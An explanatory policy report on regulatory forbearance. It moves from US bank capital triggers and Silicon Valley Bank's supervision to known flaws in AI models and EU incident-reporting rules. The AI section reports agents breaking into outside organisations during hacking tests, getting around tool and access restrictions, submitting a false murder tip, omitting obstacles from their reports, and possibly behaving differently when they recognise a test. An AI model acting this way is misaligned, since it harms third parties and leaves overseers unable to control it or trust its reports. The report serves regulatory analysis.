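Suppose a bank starts the year with $1,000 million of assets and $60 million of capital, and its property loans go bad. The table follows its leverage ratio. If the bank's risk-weighted assets were about half its total assets, the other ratios would put it in the same categories.

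| Date | Assets ($ million) | Capital ($ million) | Leverage ratio | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | 1,000 | 60 | 6.0% | Well capitalised |
| 31 March | 985 | 45 | 4.6% | Adequately capitalised |
| 30 June | 975 | 35 | 3.6% | Undercapitalised |
| 30 September | 965 | 25 | 2.6% | Significantly undercapitalised |
| 31 December | 955 | 15 | 1.6% | Critically undercapitalised |

In April the bank can still pay its owners a dividend, but only up to about $5.8 million, because a larger one would make it undercapitalised. At the end of June it becomes undercapitalised anyway. Under the U.S. Code, the bank generally has 45 days to submit a plan for restoring its capital, and the regulator has another 60 days to judge the plan. The regulator may accept only a plan that rests on realistic assumptions and does not add appreciably to the bank's risks. Any parent company must guarantee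 the plan, up to a limit. Until the regulator accepts the plan, the bank may not increase its average assets, open branches or enter new lines of business, whereas in 1983 an insolvent thrift could double in size without its regulator intervening.

The bank needs about $4 million of new capital in June to return to 4 percent. By the end of September it needs about $14 million, and the regulator may still be reviewing the plan. The bank is now significantly undercapitalised, so the regulator must take at least one measure from a list. The law presumes that the regulator will make the bank sell shares or merge, restrict its dealings with affiliated companies, and stop it paying depositors more than the going local rate. The regulator can skip any of these if it determines that the measure would not help. It can also make the bank shrink or dismiss its directors, and the bank needs the regulator's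 written approval to pay senior executives a bonus.

At the end of December the bank has $15 million of capital left, and the regulator has 90 days to close it. The regulator can do something else only if the FDIC agrees and the regulator documents why that would cost the insurance fund less in the long run. That decision lapses after another 90 days unless the regulator makes it again. If the bank is still critically undercapitalised on average during the calendar quarter that begins 270 days after it entered that category, the regulator must appoint a receiver. There is an exception for a bank that is solvent, is keeping to its plan, has sustainable earnings and is reducing its share of bad loans, if the heads of both agencies certify that they do not expect it to fail.

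Regulators can still forbear for about a year, and occasionally longer, but they have to put the decision in writing, get a second agency's consent, and keep renewing it. Before 1991, a regulator could leave a bank open by doing nothing, which is now against the law.

### Paying for the failure, and explaining it

FDICIA also requires the FDIC to resolve a failed bank by the method that costs the insurance fund least. Suppose a failed bank owes $800 million to insured depositors and $200 million to depositors above the insurance limit, and its assets will fetch $700 million. If the FDIC pays only the insured depositors, it takes over their claim to 80 percent of the assets. It recovers $560 million and loses $240 million, while the uninsured depositors lose $60 million. If it repays everyone, it loses $300 million. It can therefore protect the uninsured depositors only if a buyer will pay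 at least $60 million more for the bank with all its deposits. After consulting the president, the Treasury secretary can lift this restriction to prevent serious harm to the financial system, if the FDIC and the Federal Reserve recommend it.

When a failure costs the fund more than $50 million, the inspector general of the bank's regulator must report within six months on why the bank failed and how well the agency supervised it. Anyone can request the report. In 1991 Congress set the threshold at $25 million or 2 percent of the bank's assets, whichever was greater, and it temporarily raised the threshold to $200 million when failures multiplied after 2008.

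This inquiry makes it harder for officials to leave a failing bank to their successors, because the report also covers earlier years. The inquiry probably affects the agency more than an official who has already left. It also encourages only earlier action, since closing a bank that could have recovered does not trigger an inquiry unless the closure itself is expensive.

### The triggers in the 2008 crisis

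The economy grew in the law's early years, and no insured bank failed between June 2004 and January 2007. More than 300 failed between then and mid-2011, at a cost of almost $60 billion. The insurance fund's balance fell from $50.7 billion in early 2007 to negative $20.9 billion by the end of 2009.

GAO's 2011 audit followed the 569 banks that became undercapitalised or worse between January 2006 and September 2010. By the end of that period, 270 had failed, all at a cost to the fund. Another 223 were still in trouble, 46 had dissolved at little or no cost, and only 30 were open and out of danger. Another 25 banks failed without ever reaching a trigger.

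The fund's median loss was 27.7 percent of assets for banks that had gone through the triggers and 29.1 percent for the 25 that had not. After GAO adjusted for the banks' condition before they failed, the triggers were associated with losses 1 to 3 percentage points lower, but the difference was not statistically significant. At the median rate, the bank in the example would cost the fund about $265 million, although its accounts showed that it owned $15 million more than it owed. Some of that gap is the expense of a forced sale, but most of it must be losses that the accounts had not yet recorded.

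The comparison is a weak test of the law because all 295 failed banks operated under it. It misses any benefit the law had for every bank. For example, FDIC officials said they had seen a tendency among banks to hold spare capital to stay clear of the triggers. They also said the 90-day rule gave buyers time to inspect a failing bank, which led to higher bids. State regulators often came under pressure to spare a local bank, and they could point to the law when they closed the bank.

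The triggers seem to have shortened the last stage of a failure. Nearly half of the failed banks had been undercapitalised for two quarters or less, whereas many thrifts had stayed open for years after their own books showed they were insolvent. But the FDIC had the money to close banks in 2009, while FSLIC could not pay for closures in 1983, so the law does not explain all of the improvement.

Most of the delay now came before a bank reached the triggers. Of 252 failed banks that GAO checked, more than four-fifths had been on a regulator's watch list, typically for 631 days before they failed. Yet among 60 that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half had received no enforcement action until their last six months. Regulators acted sooner as the crisis went on, and that share fell to about 22 percent for later failures. In a joint evaluation (Federal Reserve OIG, 2011), the agencies'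 inspectors general concluded that regulators had applied the triggers properly. They attributed the disappointing results to the triggers' reliance on capital and the speed of the downturn.

### Why capital falls late

As in Japan, capital fell only once banks recorded their losses, and problem loans were an earlier warning sign. At the end of 2007, problem loans made up 3.2 percent of assets at banks that would later fail, compared with 1 percent at similar banks that survived. By mid-2009 the figures were 11.3 and 3 percent. Three banks failed in 2007 and 140 failed in 2009.

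GAO tested whether other measures would have given more warning. Its model combined capital with earnings, problem loans, securities a bank could sell quickly, and reliance on large deposits that might be withdrawn. For early 2008, the model estimated an average 20 percent chance of failure within a year for banks that later failed without reaching a trigger, compared with about 3 percent for healthy banks.

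Banks can also deliberately keep the ratio up. One way is evergreening, which Japan's banks used. Another is to sell assets that have gained value and keep those that have lost it. Suppose a bank bought two bonds for $100 million each and records both at cost. One is now worth $110 million and the other $90 million. If the bank sells the first, its recorded capital rises by $10 million, although the bank is worth the same as before.

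Examiners can help a bank delay recording its losses, sometimes with good intentions. An examiner who makes a bank write down its loans may now trigger restrictions that her agency cannot easily withhold. If she thinks the bank deserves more time, the simplest way to give it is to accept the bank's own valuation. Regulators can therefore still forbear in how they measure losses, even when the triggers are binding. Of the 270 failed banks that reached the triggers, 39 were already critically undercapitalised when they first did so. Late recording of losses could explain this, but so could a sudden collapse in property prices.

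### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank took deposits from technology companies and their investors and lent to them. Its total assets almost tripled between 2019 and 2021, while the median for 19 similar-sized banks rose by a third, according to GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024). Most of its deposits were above the insurance limit. The bank put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022, just as the thrifts' mortgages had.

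Silicon Valley Bank's capital ratios didn't reflect the losses on its bonds, because banks may carry bonds at cost if they intend to hold them until they mature. At the end of 2022 such bonds were worth about $15 billion less than their value in the group's accounts, and the group's total equity was about $16 billion. The Federal Reserve, which supervised the bank, had rated its capital planning and position as broadly meeting expectations in October 2022. Depositors fled in March 2023, and California's regulator closed the bank on 10 March, although its capital had never fallen to a level that required regulators to act.

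The Federal Reserve's supervisors knew a good deal about Silicon Valley Bank's weaknesses before it failed. The Federal Reserve's review, led by its vice chair, Michael Barr, lists 31 supervisory findings that were open on the day the bank closed, the oldest from June 2019. Examiners had marked 12 of them for immediate attention. Six of the findings concerned liquidity, the bank's ability to pay depositors who wanted their money back.

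Those six date from 2 November 2021, 16 months before the failure. The bank had recently grown past $100 billion in assets, which moved it to a stricter supervisory team. That autumn the team considered rating the bank's governance as deficient. But the previous team had called the bank satisfactory only a few months earlier, and officials decided they did not have enough support for a downgrade. They waited for another examination, which in May 2022 found serious weaknesses in the board, risk management and internal audit. Supervisors downgraded the bank on 17 August 2022.

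Under the Federal Reserve's procedures, that rating created a presumption that supervisors would take informal enforcement action. They began drafting an agreement for the bank to sign. The draft had to pass through several offices and the state regulator, and the supervisors also considered waiting for the results of further examinations. On 1 December staff warned senior officials that clients had withdrawn a net $49 billion that year and that the bank might have to sell bonds at a loss. The agreement was still a draft when the bank failed, 205 days after the downgrade.

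Staff told the review that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before criticising them, though no written policy required this. In 2021 they dropped a planned agreement about the bank's information technology because they thought policymakers would not pursue it. They were also stretched, as the banking industry's assets grew by 37 percent between 2016 and 2022 while the Federal Reserve's supervisory staff shrank by 3 percent.

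Officials had read the evidence and believed it, which is the second grade on the scale of knowledge used for the ignition switch. They also had the power to act, but no rule required them to take a stronger measure by a certain date if a finding remained unresolved. The presumption of enforcement was the closest thing to such a rule, but it had no deadline. GAO found the same gap in the Federal Reserve's general procedures, under which examiners were to consider the number of open findings but had no threshold for how many were too many. Silicon Valley Bank had three times as many open findings as the average bank in its group.

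An escalation rule would have had to take effect early to make much difference. Most of the bank's growth happened before the liquidity findings of November 2021, so a growth limit imposed in mid-2022 would have come too late. But three of the 17 findings open at the end of 2019 concerned liquidity or risk management. If the bank had been unable to expand until it fixed those, it would have had far less money to put into long-term bonds.

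The inquiry that the law requires did happen on time. The Federal Reserve OIG (2023) published its review that September and found that supervision had not kept pace with the bank's growth and complexity.

### New limits on examiners' findings

People have cited the same failure to argue for opposite reforms. A witness told the House Oversight Committee (2023) that the Federal Reserve's examiners had behaved more like management consultants and neglected the core financial risks. On this view, more rules or tougher supervision would not help unless examiners focused on the right risks. The open findings partly support this, since about half of the 31 concerned computer systems, data or outside suppliers, and only one concerned modelling interest rate risk. But six concerned liquidity, which is a core risk, and those did not lead to timely action either.

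In October 2025 the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) proposed limits on when examiners may formally criticise a bank. The final rule, published in the Federal Register (2026) on 1 September, took effect on 2 November 2026. It defines an "unsafe or unsound practice", the ground for many enforcement orders, for the first time in regulation. A practice must now depart from generally accepted standards of prudence. It must also have materially harmed the bank's finances or, if it continues, be likely to do so or to create a material risk of loss to the insurance fund.

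The rule also sets a standard for "matters requiring attention", the agencies' main kind of supervisory finding. Under the October 2025 proposal, an examiner could issue one only for a breach of banking law, or for an imprudent practice that had caused material financial harm or could reasonably be expected to cause it. Examiners could still raise lesser concerns as observations, but not as findings. The final rule kept the proposal's aims, with some changes.

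The agencies argue that examiners and bankers have limited time and should spend it on the risks that cause failures. They cite Silicon Valley Bank as an example. Supporters add that informal findings had become orders in practice. The American Action Forum, a think tank, argues that examiners had extended their discretion to matters that have little to do with a bank's health.

Critics objected that by the time harm is likely, it is often too late to prevent. The standard may also miss improbable but ruinous risks. Some commenters proposed "reasonably foreseeable" harm as the test for unsafe practices instead. Others argued that weak procedures are an early sign of financial trouble. The agencies replied that commenters had not demonstrated this link and that it did not match the agencies' experience. They kept "likely" because they considered it the best balance of probability, clarity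 and simplicity.

The agencies did accept one objection and dropped individual bankers from the definition. One person's misconduct rarely endangers a very large bank, so under the proposal someone could have made reckless loans at a large bank without consequence and then done the same at a small one.

The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's client note *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026). Those standards would therefore affect the supervision of a bank like Silicon Valley Bank. Its liquidity findings might have stood out if there had been fewer findings about passwords and suppliers. But the Federal Reserve's review identified the search for more evidence as a cause of delay, and the new definitions require more evidence. They also set no deadline for examiners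 to escalate once they have that evidence.

### The case against binding rules

A trigger designed to catch problems early will often flag healthy banks. Suppose 240 of 8,000 banks will fail within a year, and a new trigger based on problem loans catches 80 percent of those and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. It would flag 192 failing banks and 388 sound ones, so about two thirds of the flagged banks would not need restricting. Closing banks on such evidence would be unreasonable, but requiring an extra examination or a pause in rapid growth would be much easier to defend. The 1991 law already imposes more severe measures when the evidence is stronger, and the same approach could apply to earlier signals.

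Federal Reserve officials told GAO that specific criteria would restrict examiners facing new kinds of risk. In reply, GAO cited a report from the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, that accepted that rules can overlook unusual business models but argued that they guarantee a minimum response. Examiners can also use discretion to find weaknesses while rules govern the response. At Silicon Valley Bank, examiners used their judgement to find weaknesses that no formula would have listed, and a deadline for dealing with them would not have limited what the examiners looked for.

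The FDIC has moved partway towards this. Since August 2023 its examiners have had to consider enforcement when a serious finding is repeated or still uncorrected at the end of an examination cycle, and to justify in writing any decision not to escalate. GAO calculated that this rule would have required examiners to consider enforcement as early as 2019 at Signature Bank, which failed two days after Silicon Valley Bank. FDIC officials said they intended to make escalation the expected course. Examiners could avoid such a rule by writing fewer findings or closing them too soon, so someone outside the examining team would have to check for both.

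Bankers also complain that capital rules make recessions worse by stopping banks from using their capital cushion when they need it. Some regulators and industry representatives told GAO that the triggers scare off investors, who fear losing their money in a closure. Both objections are strongest when many banks are weak at once. They support Acharya and colleagues' case for raising requirements in good times, and the case for triggers that take effect before a bank has to find new investors during a panic.

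The hardest objection to answer is that governments suspend rules in a crisis. On 12 March 2023 officials used the exception for threats to the financial system and guaranteed every deposit at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, including those above the insurance limit. The FDIC estimated that the two failures would cost its fund about $22.5 billion. Withdrawals from smaller banks slowed that week and stabilised the next, but GAO could not tell what would have happened without the guarantee. It warned that depositors and banks may take more risk if they expect another one. Suspension may also favour large banks, which some officials and an industry group described to GAO in 2011 as more likely than small ones to get help or extra time.

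Still, the exception requires several named authorities to agree, and the public learns about it at once. The thrift regulators, by contrast, suspended their standards by changing accounting rules, and few people outside the industry noticed for years. The exception weakens the rule, but requiring officials to use it publicly makes forbearance much harder to hide.

Congress tried again to force earlier action in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which directed the Federal Reserve to write rules for intervening early at large bank holding companies, based on liquidity and other forward-looking measures as well as capital. The Federal Reserve proposed a rule in 2012 but never finished it. In 2024 GAO asked Congress to add triggers other than capital to the 1991 law, and GAO reported in February 2026 that Congress had not done so. In August 2026 the Federal Reserve's staff told GAO they were still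 evaluating their procedures for escalating findings.

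## Known flaws in general-purpose AI systems

Bank examiners had to investigate Silicon Valley Bank to find its weaknesses, whereas developers of general-purpose AI models publish many of their products' flaws at launch and independent firms measure others, so an authority can learn of them by reading. Acting on them is harder, because some break no rule and others appeared in tests that the law may not cover.

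### What the published figures count

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, puts factual questions to AI models and lets them decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model answered wrongly instead of declining to answer, out of all those it did not get right. In November 2026 the firm put the rate at 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra, from ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, at its maximum effort setting. In late October the rate was 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, also at maximum effort. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 11 percent at high effort, and its Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4 percent.

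These figures are easy to misread. If a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and gives wrong answers to 59 percent of the other 200, it gives 118 wrong answers, about 13 percent of all its answers. A second model that answers 500 correctly and gives wrong answers to half of the rest has a lower rate, 50 percent instead of 59, but it gives 250 wrong answers.

OpenAI reported a different flaw in its launch announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). An agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks with software tools, may find that a file it needs is missing, do what it can without it, and never mention the problem. In two of OpenAI's tests, the new models failed to report such obstacles more often than their predecessor had. The tests count these omissions, so a model can fail at the task and still do well by reporting the failure. OpenAI added instructions to Codex,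 its coding agent, that substantially reduce the omissions. The new models took fewer improper actions than their predecessor in simulated office work and scored about the same on most other tests of this kind.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes agents getting around restrictions. Claude ran commands on somebody else's server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data behind a fee or an access check, and evaded limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. The report gives examples but not the number of tasks in which Claude could have done the same and didn't, so outsiders can't tell whether the behaviour is becoming rarer.

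### A false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One form it filled in was on a police website that collects information about unsolved murders. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model suggested in the form that it might know something about one of the killings. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives.

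CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October, 81 days after it was submitted. *The Business Times* reported that the police put the delay in detecting and reporting the tip at two months and called it unacceptable. A spam filter that Anthropic did not control had prevented any harm, but a more plausible tip might have reached a detective during those 81 days.

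### The break-ins of summer 2026

The more serious incidents happened while OpenAI and Anthropic were testing how well their models could hack. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling, also took part. Both ran with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's products have.

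An OpenAI team noticed agents reaching the internet without permission in late May. The managers who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not grasp its significance, and the tests resumed after some repairs. By 11 July the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, staff linked it to the intrusion the next day, and the company told Hugging Face and the public on 21 July. OpenAI published its full technical report on 26 August, the same day that METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research published an independent investigation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described the technical report as an account of several missed warnings.

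OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to start checking its own records on 23 July. By the next day, it had found that Claude models had broken into three outside organisations during tests, with the earliest break-in in April. It notified the organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July (Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026)). In the worst case, the model reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. Two of the organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, and it was still trying to contact the third.

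Anthropic regards these incidents mainly as failures of its testing setup. It had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error by the company and its testing partner had left a connection open. That explanation fits some runs better than others. In four runs, one model carried on after concluding in its written reasoning that the target was a real company, whereas the newest model stopped when it reached the same conclusion.

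In August, Anthropic found a fourth break-in, from January, in records its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute separately reported unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5 in a test the institute ran.

### What the Commission did

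The European Commission's AI Office gained its powers to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose models on 2 August. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI companies. He describes the Office's supervision before those requests as very cooperative. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, and the commissioner in charge, Henna Virkkunen, would not name the recipients.

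In October, according to a Euronews report that Constantin (2026) describes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for more detail about the break-ins, including whether they had affected any organisation in the EU. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office judged them insufficient. On 9 October the Commission also convened a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss models escaping control.

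The next step would be formal investigations. Bloomberg reported in early December that these could open that month or slip to January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the companies' replies. If the Commission finds a breach, it can fine a company up to 3 percent of its yearly sales.

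Whether the Commission can find a breach depends on Article 2(8) of the AI Act, which exempts research, testing and development that takes place before a model goes on the market. Küsters, of the think tank cep, argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that this probably puts the Hugging Face break-in outside the Act's reporting rules. The exemption has a sensible purpose, since laboratories could hardly experiment if every failed test were a regulatory matter. According to the people who spoke to Bloomberg, the Commission may answer that the break-ins show a failure to assess risks during internal research.

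The dispute is therefore about whether the duty to assess risks applies to each model or to the company. If it applies to each model, a research model that nobody can buy is exempt, whereas a duty on the company would require any seller of powerful models to manage the risks of its laboratory too. DIGITAL SME's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face*, a commentary from an association of small technology firms, points to an easier route. GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale in Europe, and its maker already had duties to secure it and report serious incidents. That looks like the Commission's strongest ground, but it covers only the smaller part of what happened, because the research model led the break-in.

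OpenAI has apparently accepted that some of these events fall under the Act. It filed an incident report about a dormant German wiki that its agents had taken over in the spring to exchange messages, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The Commission would not say when it received the report.

### Which cases are forbearance

Most of these cases lack at least one of the three elements of forbearance: evidence of a flaw, the power to act on it, and a delay or a relaxed standard.

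| Case | Evidence with an authority | Power to act | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | Yes, published | No general rule sets an acceptable rate | Lack of power, except in high-risk uses |
| Unmentioned obstacles | Yes, published | No specific rule | Lack of power, with a partial fix available |
| Getting around restrictions | Yes, since October at the latest | Probably, in the EU, for the most powerful models | No complete fix yet, and too early to call forbearance |
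| Break-ins, before 2 August | Yes, from July | None to compel | Lack of power |
| Break-ins, since 2 August | Yes | In dispute | Not forbearance so far |
| False tip in Philadelphia | Only from October | The police do not regulate AI models | Failed detection, then lack of power |

The Commission asked its first formal questions three weeks after it got its powers and may open investigations within about five months of getting them. That is fast compared with NHTSA's four-year inquiry into Teslas braking for no reason. The Commission would be showing forbearance if the replies showed a breach and it dropped the matter, or if it interpreted the research exemption as broadly as possible to avoid deciding. If the exemption does cover the tests, the Commission lacks the power to act, and only legislators can change that.

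Nobody can yet fix the tendency of AI agents to get around restrictions. Anthropic told the Associated Press that it was changing its training to "reduce the likelihood of further misbehavior", which promises improvement but not a complete fix. But a regulator can limit the effects of a flaw even when it cannot get the flaw repaired, as with the hospital monitor that misses a rare heart rhythm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes software that the company now runs during tests to detect an agent trying to escape, block the action, end the task and alert a person. A regulator could require that kind of control without waiting for better training.

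Guessing is harder to excuse on the same grounds. If one leading model guesses on 4 percent of the questions it does not answer correctly and another on 59 percent, much of the difference must come from how their developers built and tuned them. Some of it may reflect a trade-off, since a model that declines more questions may also decline some it would have got right.

Guessing is also the clearest case of forbearance here, although legislators granted it. The AI Act sets accuracy requirements for systems in high-risk uses such as hiring, education and access to essential services, and many of these systems can run on general-purpose models. The requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them to December 2027. When it did so, anyone who followed the subject knew that such models guess, so the postponement relaxed the rules for a known flaw in systems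 already in use.

The lack of technical standards was a fair reason for some delay, because companies could not easily have shown that they complied. The Commission wanted the new start date to depend on its own later decision that standards were ready, up to a final deadline. The Council, which represents national governments, and the Parliament both rejected that and fixed the dates in the law, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. This was one improvement on the Commission's proposal, because it is easier to hold officials to a fixed date.

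### The same conditions as in banks, cars and devices

AI developers write and run most of the tests of their own models and choose what to publish, much as Japanese banks graded their own loans. Anyone can buy access to a released model and measure how often it guesses, but outsiders cannot check what an unreleased model did inside a laboratory. Almost everything known about the Hugging Face incident comes from OpenAI. Even developers do not see everything their models do, and Anthropic took about seven months to find the January break-in and about three to find the one in April.

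Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. The system card (safety document) that OpenAI published with GPT-6.2 Astra describes more signs of this than in the previous model, according to extracts the writer Zvi Mowshowitz published in November.

Flaws in AI systems are harder to prove than the ignition switch defect was. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs, and six of them, about one in 23,500, led to a break-in. If break-ins happened at random at that rate, an authority would have a 4 percent chance of seeing at least one in 1,000 such tests, and would need about 70,000 tests for a 95 percent chance. But the break-ins were clustered. Four of the six came from the same test scenario, so an authority that knew which scenario to repeat would get its evidence much faster. The most useful evidence is therefore in the developer's records, as it was with Philips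 and its foam.

A flaw this rare may still matter in a product that runs millions of tasks a day. The break-ins don't show how often the flaw would appear in such a product, because the models had been told to attack and were running without the usual safeguards. Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked the break-ins.

Customers depend on these systems, though less than a patient depends on a ventilator. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic switched off two models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all customers. NTD's *Anthropic Abruptly Disables 2 Claude Models After US Bans Use* reports that the US government had ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using them. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* describes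 customers' annoyance. Most could presumably move to a competitor's model, but a business that has built its software around one model has to test the replacement first. This dependence justifies some notice before a withdrawal and perhaps a few weeks' grace, but not years of delay.

The June order is also evidence about political pressure. In 1987, Congress made regulators go easy on weak thrifts, whereas in June the government restricted a leading developer's newest products because of a suspected flaw, and may have acted too quickly. A legal expert told Bloomberg Government that developers would have less reason to cooperate if Anthropic was right that the government's tests were inaccurate. Europe, by contrast, postponed its high-risk rules because the standards were late and it wanted to reduce the burden on companies.

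By September, OpenAI and Anthropic had both slowed or paused some training or releases, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), but neither was stopping. They only partly resemble the thrifts, because an insolvent thrift's owners gambled when they had nothing left to lose, while OpenAI and Anthropic have a great deal to lose. Their reason to keep going is closer to that of the sound Texas banks of the 1980s, since a company that holds back alone loses ground to its rivals.

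The AI Office's staffing looks similar to that of regulators in the other industries. Before its enforcement powers began, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. They can call on a scientific panel of 60 outside experts, and the office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser and opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. Still, if Anthropic handed over the 481 million records it searched, each of the 40 would have about 12 million to read. Anthropic had to use Claude for much of its own search. The office would need similar software or have to rely on the company's summary, as FDA staff often rely on device makers' word that a recall has worked.

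National authorities handle enforcement for most other AI systems. 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* reports the Commission's warning that this will work only if member states properly designate those authorities and give them enough resources.

### Disclosure at launch

OpenAI more or less announced a flaw at launch when it reported that its new models more often failed to mention obstacles. GM and Philips did not disclose their products' flaws when they went on sale. When a flaw is published, an authority cannot claim that the information was lost in its files, the excuse that kept GM's ignition switch in use. Disclosure also lets customers protect themselves, for example by checking an agent's work against a list of what it was supposed to do.

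But disclosing a flaw can make it seem settled. Medical device labels named known problems without showing how often they happened, and a sentence in a launch report has the same limit. Buyers can learn from it that the flaw exists, but those who use the model outside Codex also need to know how common the flaw is without OpenAI's added instructions.

### Hosted models and released weights

Most of the models in this account are hosted, meaning they run on computers the developer controls or rents and customers reach them over the internet. The developer can change such a model for everyone at once, or withdraw it, as Anthropic did in June. Customers don't have to bring a hosted model in for repair, whereas a ventilator recall takes years and a car recall usually misses some cars.

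This makes a short wait less risky than it is for a bank or an implant, because the authority can still end it on any day. It also weakens the usual reasons for a long wait, because withdrawal does less harm when the developer can restore the old version as easily as it took it down. The drawback is that frequent updates make it hard to tell whether a fix worked, as has already happened with driving software.

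Some developers instead publish their models' weights, the numbers produced by training, which let anyone with suitable computers run a copy. If a released model has a dangerous flaw, the developer can issue a corrected version but can't retrieve existing copies or make people switch. An authority that waits until after release therefore loses its strongest remedy. OpenAI expects many outside models, including open ones, to match its research model's hacking abilities soon. Authorities would need to act on the open models before release, but the research exemption puts their power to do so in doubt.

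### A ban within months

The EU has acted quickly against one AI flaw. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to simplify the AI Act did not ban AI that makes sexual images of real people. In March 2026 the Council and the Parliament each added a ban to their negotiating positions. The final law, adopted on 8 July, bans AI systems that create realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without consent, as well as AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

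Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, probably prompted the ban. Early in 2026, people were using Grok to turn ordinary photographs of women into sexual images. CBS News' *X and Grok AI users can still digitally undress people without consent* reports that the problem persisted. According to Cuatrecasas, the Council had "nudifier apps" in general in mind, so Grok was probably not the ban's only target.

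Almost every condition that favours delay was missing. A victim could see the image and knew what had caused the harm. A reporter could prove the flaw without a laboratory, by reproducing it with a photograph and a request. No hospital or business depended on the feature, and few politicians would defend it.

The ban also has a workable test. It applies to a developer if making such images is the system's purpose, or if the result is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the developer has not taken reasonable and adequate technical measures to prevent it. An official can check reproducibility in an afternoon. The test would cover few of the agents' break-ins, which happened in one run out of thousands.

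## What AI incident laws require of companies and of regulators

The EU's ban on AI-made sexual images, which took effect on 2 December 2026, covers a flaw that legislators could describe in advance. For flaws nobody has described yet, the EU and three American states rely on incident reports, which companies must send to an authority, usually within days, when an AI system has done serious harm. Forbearance becomes possible once the authority has the report, and the laws require far less of the authority from then on than they do of companies.

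### Seven days to act

The EU AI Act's *Article 73* covers high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to choose staff. The company that puts the system on the market, called the provider, must report a serious incident to the authorities of the country where it happened. An incident is serious if it leads to a death or serious harm to health, seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, infringes EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or seriously harms property or the environment. The provider must report as soon as it finds a causal link to its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and at most 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone died and 2 days if the incident disrupted critical infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report first.

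These final deadlines run from the day the company learns of the incident, so it has less room than an American carmaker to gain time by studying the problem. Article 73 also protects evidence. The provider must investigate and correct the problem, but during the investigation it must tell the authority before changing the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. A similar rule might have helped NHTSA investigate the red-light incidents in Joppa.

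The authority must take "appropriate measures" within seven days of receiving the report. Article 73 refers to the measures in a 2019 EU regulation on checking products, which requires authorities to withdraw, recall or ban a product that presents a serious risk if nothing else would remove the risk. If a provider learns of a death on 1 March, it has until 11 March to report it. If it reports on 11 March, the authority has until 18 March to act.

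An official could still wait, because the 2019 regulation does not oblige her to order a recall if she decides that the risk isn't serious. A week is also too short to find out why a complicated system failed, so hasty findings of "no serious risk" may be common. Article 73 even allows for inaction, since national authorities must notify the Commission of every serious incident "whether or not they have taken action on it". These notices do give the Commission evidence of the incidents. But unlike American bank regulators that leave a nearly insolvent bank open, the authorities don't have to give reasons for doing nothing, and Article 73 sets no penalty for missing the seven-day deadline.

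The European Union's Digital Omnibus (Regulation 2026/1744) gives the AI Office sole charge of most products that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI built into the largest online platforms. Providers report serious incidents with high-risk systems of these kinds to the AI Office instead of national authorities, and the AI Office must meet the same seven-day deadline.

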